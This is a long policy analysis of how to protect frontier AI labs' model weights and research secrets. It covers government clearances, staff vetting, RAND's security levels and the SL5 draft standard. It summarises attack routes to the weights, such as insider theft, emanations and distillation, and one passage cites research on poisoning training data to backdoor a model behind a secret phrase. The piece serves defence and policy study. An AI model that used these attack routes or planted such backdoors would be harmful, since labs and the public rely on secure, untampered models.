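Harris and Harris recommended building new research sites far from large towns, because laser microphones and similar devices can pick up conversations in a city office from a distance. They expected some researchers to refuse to move, but suspected that many of the best would put up with it because they see the work as a calling.

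### What supporters hope to gain

The NISPOM is designed to stop foreign intelligence services from getting secrets through investors, employees and visitors as well as computers. CMMC Level 3 is also designed to stop capable attackers, but it deals mainly with computer systems and doesn't cover who owns the company. If the danger is theft by states, the NISPOM's broader coverage is the best reason to prefer it.

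Running labs as cleared facilities would be especially useful for protecting secrets other than the weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual insights could let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Encryption can't protect what an employee remembers, but a lab can limit how many people learn it, vet them, and make sure nobody is eavesdropping. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, which would make such limits practical.

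He also pointed out that some private trading firms keep such secrets very well. He thought labs could do the same against ordinary economic espionage, and would need the government only once China made stealing from them a high priority. He based this on an estimate from an unnamed security expert, who thought that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. This is one person's guess, but no better public estimate seems to exist.

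A clearance would also make it easier for the government to share what it knows about threats. Harris and Harris found in 2025 that labs were not getting regular threat updates from the intelligence agencies. Cleared executives could read classified reports, and labs would report suspicious approaches to the FBI and DCSA. If the same recruiter had approached people at three companies, the government could warn a fourth.

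The third benefit supporters see is that a named executive would have to answer for security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two serious vulnerabilities there that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out. He said security staff and management had known about them for months without fixing them. Another former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, but expected to lose their power if they fell behind in the race. Under the NISPOM, one of those leaders would have to sign the yearly certification, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. The NISPOM itself, though, penalizes a company only by taking away its classified work.

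Harris and Harris went further and claimed that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. They interviewed former intelligence officials, among others, and may be right. But outsiders can't check the claim, because most of the sources are anonymous and parts of the published report are blacked out.

### How far supporters would go

Many supporters want much more than a facility clearance. Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview, quoted in *Control Plane*, that intelligence agencies should "at the very least" run the labs' security. In his essay, he predicted some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes a scenario in which the government takes direct control of development. A cleared lab, by contrast, would still belong to its shareholders and choose its own research.

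Harris and Harris wanted the defense model's level of protection but doubted the existing clearance process. Intelligence professionals told them that the process for Top Secret clearances takes too long and leaves out a lot of useful information, including much that is public. They suggested using private background checks instead, with an executive order linking those checks to access. They also thought that defenses alone would fail, and that the government should disrupt foreign AI projects through offensive operations. Most of the officials and specialists they consulted didn't think the government could run an AI project well day-to-day, so Harris and Harris proposed limiting its role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of things like security.

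Deogin (2024) objected to the whole approach in *Against Aschenbrenner*, arguing that describing AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous rivalry that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe. If the United States put its labs under military security, China might well take this as a sign that it should do the same and spend more on spying. However, a state that already wants the weights knows they are valuable, however they are guarded.

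So far, the government hasn't reacted as Aschenbrenner expected. He forecast a security crackdown, but Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that commercial deals and looser export controls had gone against that forecast. Aschenbrenner also predicted in June 2024 that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but successful espionage is usually secret, so it is hard to tell whether he was right.

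### Weapons laboratories and secret aircraft

The United States has done difficult research in closed rooms for eighty years. Supporters can cite this record in reply to the objection that AI research depends on fast, informal exchange and would suffer in such conditions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has about 9,000 employees (OpenAI, 2026). Its director, Kimberly Budil, is also president of the company that manages the laboratory for the government, so the arrangement allows for private management. Aircraft makers have worked in secret too. Lockheed's F-117 stealth fighter first flew in 1981, seven years before the Air Force admitted that it existed.

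Aschenbrenner's historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, a possible material for controlling a nuclear reaction. German scientists had measured it incorrectly, and without Fermi's figures they turned to heavy water, which set their program back badly. The example shows that secrecy can be very valuable, but Fermi only had to withhold a paper, not work in a secure facility.

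Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow the labs down and, like IFP, sees that no lab would want to slow down alone. But he argues that the country would be better off with every lab working 10 percent slower than with a lead that China could steal entirely. This is a good argument if the numbers are about right. However, the 10 percent is only an illustration, and closed rooms might slow research by much more. Thieves also might not get everything, in which case the country would be giving up speed to protect a lead it would partly have kept anyway.

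Frontier labs differ most clearly from weapons laboratories in that they sell to the public. Livermore doesn't sell its warhead designs, and the Air Force never had to let millions of people use the F-117 every day. A lab that put every machine running its chatbot in a sealed building with no outside connections, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would have no product to sell.

Weapons laboratories also operated in secret from the start, whereas AI labs would have to convert to secrecy. Their researchers rely heavily on open-source software from the internet, many are foreign citizens, and they are used to talking freely with friends at other companies. Harris and Harris reported that several teams had studied whether an existing data center could be upgraded to resist the most capable states, and that their preliminary conclusion was that it couldn't, so a lab would need a new one. The government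 also pays for work on warheads and bombers, while at an AI lab, private investors who expect a return would have to accept any delays security caused.

A lab could avoid some of these problems by closing only part of itself, such as the teams and machines working on its next model. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction on its own, according to Financial Times reporting that Wilkins describes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. A closed section could protect research methods for as long as they remained useful, but it would protect the model's weights only until the lab released the model and copied the weights to the servers its customers use.

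## The case for government vetting of lab staff

Walls and guards don't protect a lab's secrets from its own staff, and an engineer with the right permissions may be able to copy a model's weights. The government could vet lab employees as it vets cleared workers at defense companies, even if it adopted none of the NISPOM's other rules.

### How a person gets a clearance

A government agency or a cleared company has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance. The NISPOM lets companies request clearances only for employees whose work requires them. It also forbids companies to build up a reserve of cleared staff, so under the present rule a lab couldn't clear everyone as a precaution.

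The applicant first fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, which asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. Many of the questions go back seven or ten years, and lying on the form is a crime. The *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025) lists a new consolidated questionnaire among the achievements of the government's vetting reforms.

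Investigators then check the answers. DCSA performs about 95 percent of the federal government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), and about two dozen other agencies perform the rest. For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly check records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant, such as relatives, neighbors and former colleagues.

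The government is reducing its investigation tiers from five to three. GAO's *Federal Workforce* described this change as still in progress in May 2025. The Moderate tier covers Secret clearances and the High tier covers Top Secret. Both also cover some sensitive jobs that involve no classified information, so statistics for a tier are only a rough guide to the corresponding clearance.

Finally, an adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible. The standard is Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in 2017 and has 13 guidelines:

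- Loyalty and foreign ties: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and foreign preference.
- Private life: sexual behavior, alcohol consumption, drug involvement, psychological conditions, and financial considerations.
- Honesty and respect for the law: personal conduct and criminal conduct.
- Work: handling protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology.

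Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. Unpaid debts count against an applicant, for example, because someone short of money may be tempted to sell secrets. They count for less if they came from a medical emergency and the applicant is repaying them. The adjudicator then considers the "whole person", including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether they have changed, and whether anyone could use the conduct to blackmail them. If doubt remains, the directive requires the adjudicator to decide against the applicant.

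A contractor's employee who faces denial of a clearance receives a written statement of the reasons. They can respond in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and can then appeal to a board there. Going further is very hard, because the Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since generally refused to review the merits of these decisions.

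Some of the guidelines would probably matter more at AI labs than at the average defense firm. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the legal research institute LawAI studied how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. It warned that the standards on drug use could disqualify or discourage people, especially in Silicon Valley, and that adjudicators apply them inconsistently. Many researchers also have family abroad, which falls under the foreign influence guideline even when the researchers are US citizens.

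### Why periodic reinvestigation ended

For decades, the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten. Between investigations, it relied mostly on employees and their employers to report problems.

On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had received the clearance in 2008, so his reinvestigation was still years away. He kept his clearance after Texas police arrested him in 2010 for firing a gun through his ceiling, and after he told police in Rhode Island, a few weeks before the attack, that he was hearing voices.

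In 2015, hackers stole vetting files on over 22 million federal employees and contractor personnel from the Office of Personnel Management, according to Czyz's testimony for GAO, *Personnel Vetting* (2026). The theft discredited the computer systems behind reinvestigations, though it didn't show that reinvestigations were too infrequent. The president told the Defense Department to build new systems. Meanwhile, the backlog of unfinished investigations grew, passing 700,000 in 2018.

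That year the government began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal personnel vetting. Its main change for people who already have clearances is continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking records on them. The checks cover criminal activity, credit, suspicious financial transactions, foreign travel, terrorism and public records, among other things.

The *PV Admin Transition Report* said the whole national security workforce was enrolled by January 2025. Executive Gov, a news site on federal agencies, reported that about 948,000 of those enrolled, or roughly a quarter, came from industry, which implies a total of about 3.8 million. DCSA stopped taking requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. Contractors' employees will instead update their questionnaires every five years, according to Executive Gov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026).

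### What happens after an alert

Rap Back is an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and matches them against new arrests. If a cleared engineer is enrolled and the police arrest her for drunk driving and take her fingerprints, the FBI notifies DCSA. After a pilot program, DCSA began extending Rap Back to the wider industry workforce in February 2026 (DCSA, 2026).

DCSA staff first check that the alert is about the right person, that the government didn't already know about the incident, and that it is serious enough to pursue. The engineer should have reported the arrest herself, and it will help her if she did so promptly.

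If the alert needs further investigation, DCSA asks the engineer or her company's security officer for an explanation and may collect the police and court records. An adjudicator then applies the guidelines on alcohol and criminal conduct. She might well keep her clearance after a single arrest if she got treatment and had no further trouble. A pattern of arrests could lead to a statement of reasons and eventually revocation, but she would have the same right to a hearing as a new applicant.

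In an urgent case, the government can suspend an employee's access while it investigates, and the company has to keep her away from classified material. At a lab, the equivalent would be canceling her permissions on the systems that hold the weights. The lab would need to be able to do this within minutes, because she might otherwise hear about the suspension while she still had access.

Czyz reported that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. At the latest rate, there is roughly one alert a year for every ten of the 3.8 million people now enrolled. Many are presumably minor, but contractors don't know how quickly DCSA deals with the serious ones. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that contractors had asked for data on this and that DCSA was gathering more.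 The agency has also had trouble reaching some people who set off alerts.

Continuous vetting would probably have picked up Alexis's arrest in 2010, but it might have missed his conversation with the police in 2013, which didn't lead to an arrest. The system detects events that leave a record, which may or may not be enough to find spies.

### The unfinished computer system

The Defense Department began developing the new system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It missed that date and later targets for 2023 and 2024. DCSA stopped development in early 2024 to rethink the project, and the department decided to modernize the old systems instead of replacing them completely. It now aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027.

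Czyz reported that the department had spent $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024, including about $1.1 billion to develop NBIS and $1.3 billion to keep the old systems running. The department expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. In September 2025, GAO told Congress that it had made 15 recommendations to the department on the program's management and cybersecurity.

By February 2026 GAO considered the new cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule. The program hadn't identified its critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the earliest finishing date, or analyzed the overall risk of delay. Program officials replied that a critical path would misrepresent the flexible way they develop software. That is a weak answer from a program that was already years late, though it may be true of small pieces of work. At least 46 percent of the NBIS milestones in the reform plan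 had slipped since April 2025, and the reform as a whole has moved from 2026 to 2028.

At a congressional hearing that month, DCSA's acting director, Justin Overbaugh, said the agency had taken on so many missions that it "failed to achieve its core purpose altogether", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*. MeriTalk's *DCSA Acting Director Pledges NBIS Schedule by Spring* reports that he also promised a detailed schedule by March or April.

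Continuous vetting works without the finished system because agencies enroll people in older ones. But a third of the agencies GAO surveyed for a May 2025 report said the system's delays had disrupted continuous vetting. Labs joining now would arrive in the middle of the switch from the old systems to the new one.

### How long a clearance takes

The government's goal for the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances is 114 days. Czyz put the actual average at 206 days in early 2025. *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers, gives 205 days for late 2025, so the government-wide figure has hardly changed. Applicants from industry wait longer, and their wait has been growing. ClearanceJobs reported the latest figures from a meeting of the committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security.

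| Population and period | Top Secret, days | Secret, days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, October to December 2025 | 205 | 92 | *DCSA Processing Times* |
| Industry, October to December 2025 | 227 | 156 | ClearanceJobs |
| Industry, latest figures in 2026 | 243 | 197 | ClearanceJobs |

The latest processing time for a Secret clearance is 41 days longer than the figure used in the earlier estimate of how long a facility clearance takes. With the latest figure, that estimate would be nearly eight months.

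Investigations have become much faster. *What DCSA Actually Does*, another guide for employers, reports that the average High-tier investigation fell from 163 days in the spring of 2025 to 57 in early 2026, against a goal of 45. For industry applicants, the longest stage of a Top Secret clearance is now adjudication, the decision itself, which takes 126 of the 243 days, compared with 97 for the investigation and 20 for initiation. At a meeting of the same committee in March, an industry representative asked DCSA why adjudication was taking longer (NISPPAC, 2026). Faster investigations may simply have moved the backlog from investigators to adjudicators.

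The backlog of investigations is also growing again. DCSA officials told the committee that it rose in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, mainly because agencies and companies had requested more initial vetting since February. Even CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

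These averages need some caution. GAO checked a sample of the timeliness data that the intelligence director's office used to oversee the process in fiscal 2024 and found 86 percent of it inaccurate, a third of it by at least 20 percent. Most errors came from a calculation method that made clearances look faster than they were. Agencies said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward, so some of the apparent slowdown since 2022 may only reflect the correction. GAO said in 2026 that the office still hadn't fixed its data problems. The official count also leaves out the days an applicant spends on the questionnaire and, usually, the slowest tenth of cases.

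DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted an agency official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the results to a human. That could speed up individual steps, but the latest figures for industry don't show an improvement yet.

### What the government can see and a lab can't

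With an applicant's consent, a private employer can buy a report on their court records, past jobs and, in many cases, credit. It can't search intelligence files, so if a US agency has learned that a foreign intelligence service is paying an applicant, the lab may have no way of finding out. The lab also can't see the reports that banks file on suspicious transactions. Most private employers can't search the FBI's criminal records unless a law authorizes it for their industry, and federal law bars most of them from using lie detectors to screen applicants.

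Access to the government's secret files is the strongest reason for involving it in vetting. A lab can already learn about most bankruptcies, lawsuits and fake degrees. The government would mainly help in the rare cases where its files contain a warning, and only the government knows how often that happens.

People with access to weights are also obvious targets. Cleared contractors sent DCSA more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal 2025, and the agency identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, including AI-enabled software. The most common method, used in 28 percent of incidents, was to approach experts, often by requesting a consultation or peer review or inviting them to a conference. AI researchers receive such offers all the time, and nearly all are innocent. Labs without clearances don't have the same duty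 to report suspicious contacts, so there is no comparable count for them.

Vetting would create its own risk. The government would hold a file on everyone who could reach a lab's weights, with details of their debts, relatives and past mistakes, which is almost exactly what a foreign recruiter would want. The 2015 theft of background-check records from the Office of Personnel Management shows that this risk is realistic. A lab should find out how well the government protects these files before handing over its employees' details.

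### Whom to vet, and who decides

The simplest option is to vet everyone at the lab. This would cover people who know valuable research ideas as well as those who handle the weights, and nobody would have to keep track of who belonged to which group. But it would also subject salespeople and lawyers to questions about their drinking and marriages, for little benefit.

Vetting only people with access to the weights would be less intrusive and much cheaper. Deciding who they are is difficult. Besides researchers, the group should include system administrators, some security staff, and technicians who service the machines, even if they work for a cloud provider. The lab would also have to restrict access properly, because vetting a few dozen senior researchers doesn't accomplish much if half the company can copy the weights.

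The other choice is whether the government makes the decision or only advises the lab. If the government decides, every lab follows the same standard, employees have a formal right to a hearing, and a lab can't ignore a warning about someone because they are a brilliant engineer. The drawback is that officials could veto who does certain jobs at a private company, with very little oversight from the courts. A government that disliked a lab, or a researcher's politics, might misuse that power.

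A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers labs help with vetting. If the government only advises, a lab could send it the names of consenting employees and decide for itself how to respond to any warning, perhaps by moving someone to a team without access instead of firing them. But the reasons for a warning could be classified, and few managers would ignore a warning they couldn't evaluate. The advice would then have much the same effect as a government decision, except that the employee would have nowhere to appeal. The arrangement should at least let employees respond before they lose access.

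The government already vets some private workers who don't hold clearances, including those in secure areas of airports. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* describes an audit which found that airport workers had received badges before their background checks were complete, that some checks used inaccurate identity information, and that some workers had been left out of the FBI's continuous monitoring. A lab could easily make the first mistake by giving a new engineer an account on the training cluster on their first day, before their check is complete.

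According to the same report, the statute that gives agencies access to criminal records for national security checks requires the person's written consent and allows agencies to use or disclose the records only for authorized purposes. An advisory program would therefore need clear authority to run the checks and to tell a lab the results.

### One lab's staff as an example

A hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees, 500 of whom can access the weights, could seek Top Secret clearances for the 500 or Secret clearances for all 5,000. For simplicity, this example assumes that all employees are US citizens, as clearances generally require, and that new people equal to a fifth of each group need vetting each year.

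The number of people waiting at any moment is the number who join in a year, multiplied by the wait in days and divided by 365. For the smaller group, that is 100 × 243 ÷ 365, or about 67 people.

| | Top Secret for 500 people | Secret for all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New people a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Current wait for industry | 243 days | 197 days |
| People waiting at any moment | 67 | 540 |
| People waiting, if they could start after a preliminary check | 6 | 22 |
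| Alerts a year from continuous vetting | about 50 | about 500 |
| First round, as a share of DCSA's yearly investigations | 0.025% | 0.25% |

DCSA conducts around 2 million background investigations a year, so even the larger option would barely affect its total workload. Vetting everyone at five labs of this size would add 1.25 percent in the first year. LawAI puts the cost of a new Top Secret clearance at upwards of $5,000, so clearing the group of 500 would cost at least $2.5 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

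The main harm would come from delay. A new hire who has to wait eight months to access the model weights may take a job with a competitor that doesn't require vetting. To keep the lab running, existing staff would presumably have to keep their access during the first round of vetting, so the lab would have little more protection than before until that round ended.

The preliminary check makes the biggest difference because it lets someone start work while the investigation continues. In early 2026 it took an average of 23 days for High-tier positions and 8 for Moderate ones. Those averages combine federal and contractor personnel, and the usual interim clearance for contractors is a separate procedure with no published timetable, so a lab might not get clearances as quickly. LawAI also heard that some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that the clearances are of little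 use. A lab could give new engineers other work until they receive full clearance, which is much easier with 67 people than with 540.

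## The case for a standard written for model weights

Officials wrote the defense rules mainly for documents and drawings, which people have to read. A machinist can't make a part without seeing the drawing, so the rules specify who may see it and rely on those people to protect it. Hardly anyone at a lab needs to read a model's weights, because computers process them and staff and customers need only the results. RAND noted in 2024 that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so a lab can require people to use the model through a restricted interface that prevents copying. A standard written for weights could therefore try to prevent even trusted employees from taking a copy.

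Existing standards also have gaps where AI data centers are unusual. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, they rarely call for enough protection against emanations (stray signals that a spy can use to reconstruct data). It also argues that the networks linking AI chips would need substitutes for some ordinary controls.

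### Thirty-eight ways to get at the weights

Most proposals for such a standard start from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It lists 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for real cases that weren't public.

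| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software the lab hasn't updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training a copycat model on the original's answers |
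| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up a computer's emanations |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment the lab buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting a spy hired |

Only 15 of the 38 methods belong to the first four categories, which cover ordinary computer security. RAND stressed that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. Some of the methods are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The attack on LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

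RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skills, staff, infrastructure and existing access. RAND and its experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class, by how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two classes that include states. A company that prepared only for criminals could easily overlook those eight.

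The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. Many of the national security experts said most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND warned that its scores might understate the threat, partly for this reason.

### The five security levels

Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to a class of attacker. RAND generally put a defense in the lowest level where attackers could carry out the attack it was meant to stop, then adjusted each level's list of defenses with its experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

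| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, commercial security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
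| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a terabyte would take about 116 days to leave through one cable. The same cable could carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a thousand customers reading at 25 tokens a second each. But a lab with millions of customers would need many such cables, and a thief who controlled several could send a different part of the weights through each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought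 it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a model couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. They agreed much more about confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of a computer while a chip processes it. Many independently called it an important next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in 2024.

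RAND incorporated the defense rules into its security levels. SL3 includes SP 800-171 and, in the future, CMMC Level 3. SL4 adds the FedRAMP High baseline, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most tightly held Top Secret intelligence. But the Defense Department chose the CMMC Level 3 requirements to resist advanced persistent threats, while RAND placed them at a level meant to stop criminals and insiders, and added many other requirements even at that level.

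RAND described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It said that SL5 was impossible in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about what was needed at the top of the scale. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 was enough against any attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

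### From levels to a standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft drew on about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from the labs. Senior security officials at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse every requirement. The task force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

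The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The main parts of its design are:

- A network with no outside connections, which can link several sites through encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one isn't enough to expose the data.
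- "Weight enclaves" inside that network, where all machines with direct access to the weights must stay. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. A physical limit on bandwidth restricts what can leave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices.
- Buildings based on the government's construction rules for SCIFs, including any remote office where researchers use the network.
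- Five tiers of private vetting. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present.
- AI chips that can keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the computer's main processor for this protection.

Under these rules, labs that spread a training run over several distant data centers might have to stop doing so, because the sites exchange too much data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, carrying updates between sites on storage devices once a day. They are also unsure whether long-distance encrypted lines can withstand attacks by a state, and whether private vetting can be good enough without the government's help.

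The draft partly avoids the problem of a lab sealing off its own product, because it is mainly meant for labs close to automating AI research. At such a lab, a model may be worth more doing research internally than answering customers' questions. The lab could therefore keep its best model in the enclaves and sell a weaker one. The enclaves would fully protect the best model only until the lab decided to sell it too.

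Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay, a list of changes and additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls that SP 800-171 draws on. A company that already uses the catalog can see what is new, and the task force doesn't have to rewrite the ordinary controls. The task force plans to map the draft to the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also promises working prototypes and proposals for research partnerships with government agencies such as DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

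The government has begun writing its own AI security guidance. In August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for overlays that apply the same catalog to AI systems, and it took comments on an outline for one overlay until February 2026. The law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft, SP 800-239, which analyzes threats to AI data centers and makes basic recommendations. Neither the overlays nor the draft is a finished standard for keeping weights from a foreign state.

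Labs also need to protect more than their weights. RAND has since drawn up a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, and listed 44 ways to steal them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, pointed out that nothing similar existed for tampering, such as training a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase. They cited research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this to models of several sizes. A limit on outgoing data won't stop a spy who poisons the training data, because the spy doesn't need to take anything out.

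### Where the labs stand

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after a run of security lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, put the leading labs at roughly SL3, which on RAND's definitions means they could probably resist a crime syndicate but not a state. The essay credited Anthropic with some progress toward SL4. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, and it limits outgoing data, though it enforces that limit through its network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. OpenAI may be doing similar things but has published less about them.

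This is one writer's judgment, not an audit, and it may be generous. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company began a limited release. SL3 requires a lab's suppliers to be about as secure as the lab itself, and this incident suggests that at least one was not, although using a model isn't the same as copying its weights. In March, Anthropic had also mistakenly exposed information about the model and, separately, some of its own source code.

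The essay recommended starting with models that labs use only internally, including versions without safeguards and models that researchers have trained to behave badly. These can be more dangerous than any model for sale, and a lab can isolate them without cutting off its customers. For the riskiest of these models, the essay recommended security good enough to stop routine state operations, which means at least SL4.

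### What makes a security regime work

A list of controls doesn't make anyone follow it. The seven regimes that Mitch and colleagues compared (one of their lists has eight) include two for defense contractors: the industrial security program for classified information and the DFARS clause on cybersecurity. The others were:

- Chemicals: the government let high-risk plants choose how to meet 18 security goals, but a 2020 review found its cybersecurity guidance had gone more than a decade without an update.
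- Electricity: an industry body ran voluntary standards that some companies didn't fully follow, until Congress gave it the power to impose penalties in 2005.
- Nuclear power: operators need a license to run a plant, and the regulator can suspend or revoke it.
- Cloud services: FedRAMP was so slow to authorize providers that some agencies used unauthorized ones.
- Health records: the government relied mostly on self-assessment at first and found widespread failures when it began auditing.
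- Payment cards: some of the scanning tools that checked companies' networks missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Mitch and colleagues found that companies were less likely to comply fully without independent checks. Under the DFARS clause, one of their examples, the Defense Department let contractors vouch for themselves, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic measures such as multi-factor login. Regulators also needed enough staff, and they generally used penalties sparingly, with the aim of getting problems fixed. Companies complied more readily when the rules suited their size and risk, and when they had helped write them.

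Security requirements can be written as precise rules or flexible goals, and both have drawbacks. One security manager liked the precise rules for classified information because they were easy to understand. Other interviewees found precise rules too rigid, and one security expert warned that companies may meet each rule and assume they are secure. Flexible goals leave room for new technology but need a capable regulator to judge each company's plan. For AI, Mitch and colleagues favored a mix of the two.

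They described four ways to govern AI security and rated each:

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that requires high-risk developers to meet security standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
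| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The first proposal would give a standard for weights the most force. Congress would put a Commerce Department institute in charge, with power to inspect labs and suspend their operations. Developers would be sorted into three tiers by how much computing they used to train their models. Those that used more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to show that they could defend against attacks by states, and government teams would try to break into their systems. Labs would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the law would protect employees who reported violations.

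In their example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. To increase the pressure after that, the regulator would have to rely on public disclosure or on stopping the lab from training or releasing models.

Mitch and colleagues don't recommend any one approach or mix of approaches, because they think the choice depends mainly on how dangerous one expects AI to be. Their ratings are judgments about hypothetical regimes. They had too little public data to tell which existing regime had produced the best security, and they interviewed few people then working at AI labs.

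### The cost of starting again

A new standard has no trained assessors, no contract clauses and no court decisions on what its terms mean. CMMC built on SP 800-171 and still took about six years to go from announcement to its first contracts. If the SL5 draft took as long, it would become binding in 2032, at least three years after the task force wants labs to be ready.

Supporters have two good replies. The first is that there are only a few frontier labs, while the Defense Department has to check thousands of contractors. Mitch and colleagues thought a regulator could deal with each lab directly. Government teams that already test contractors' defenses could test the labs too, so the regulator wouldn't need a new industry of private assessors. The second is that RAND, the task force and the Foundation for American Innovation would all keep existing controls as the lower layer and add what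 AI requires.

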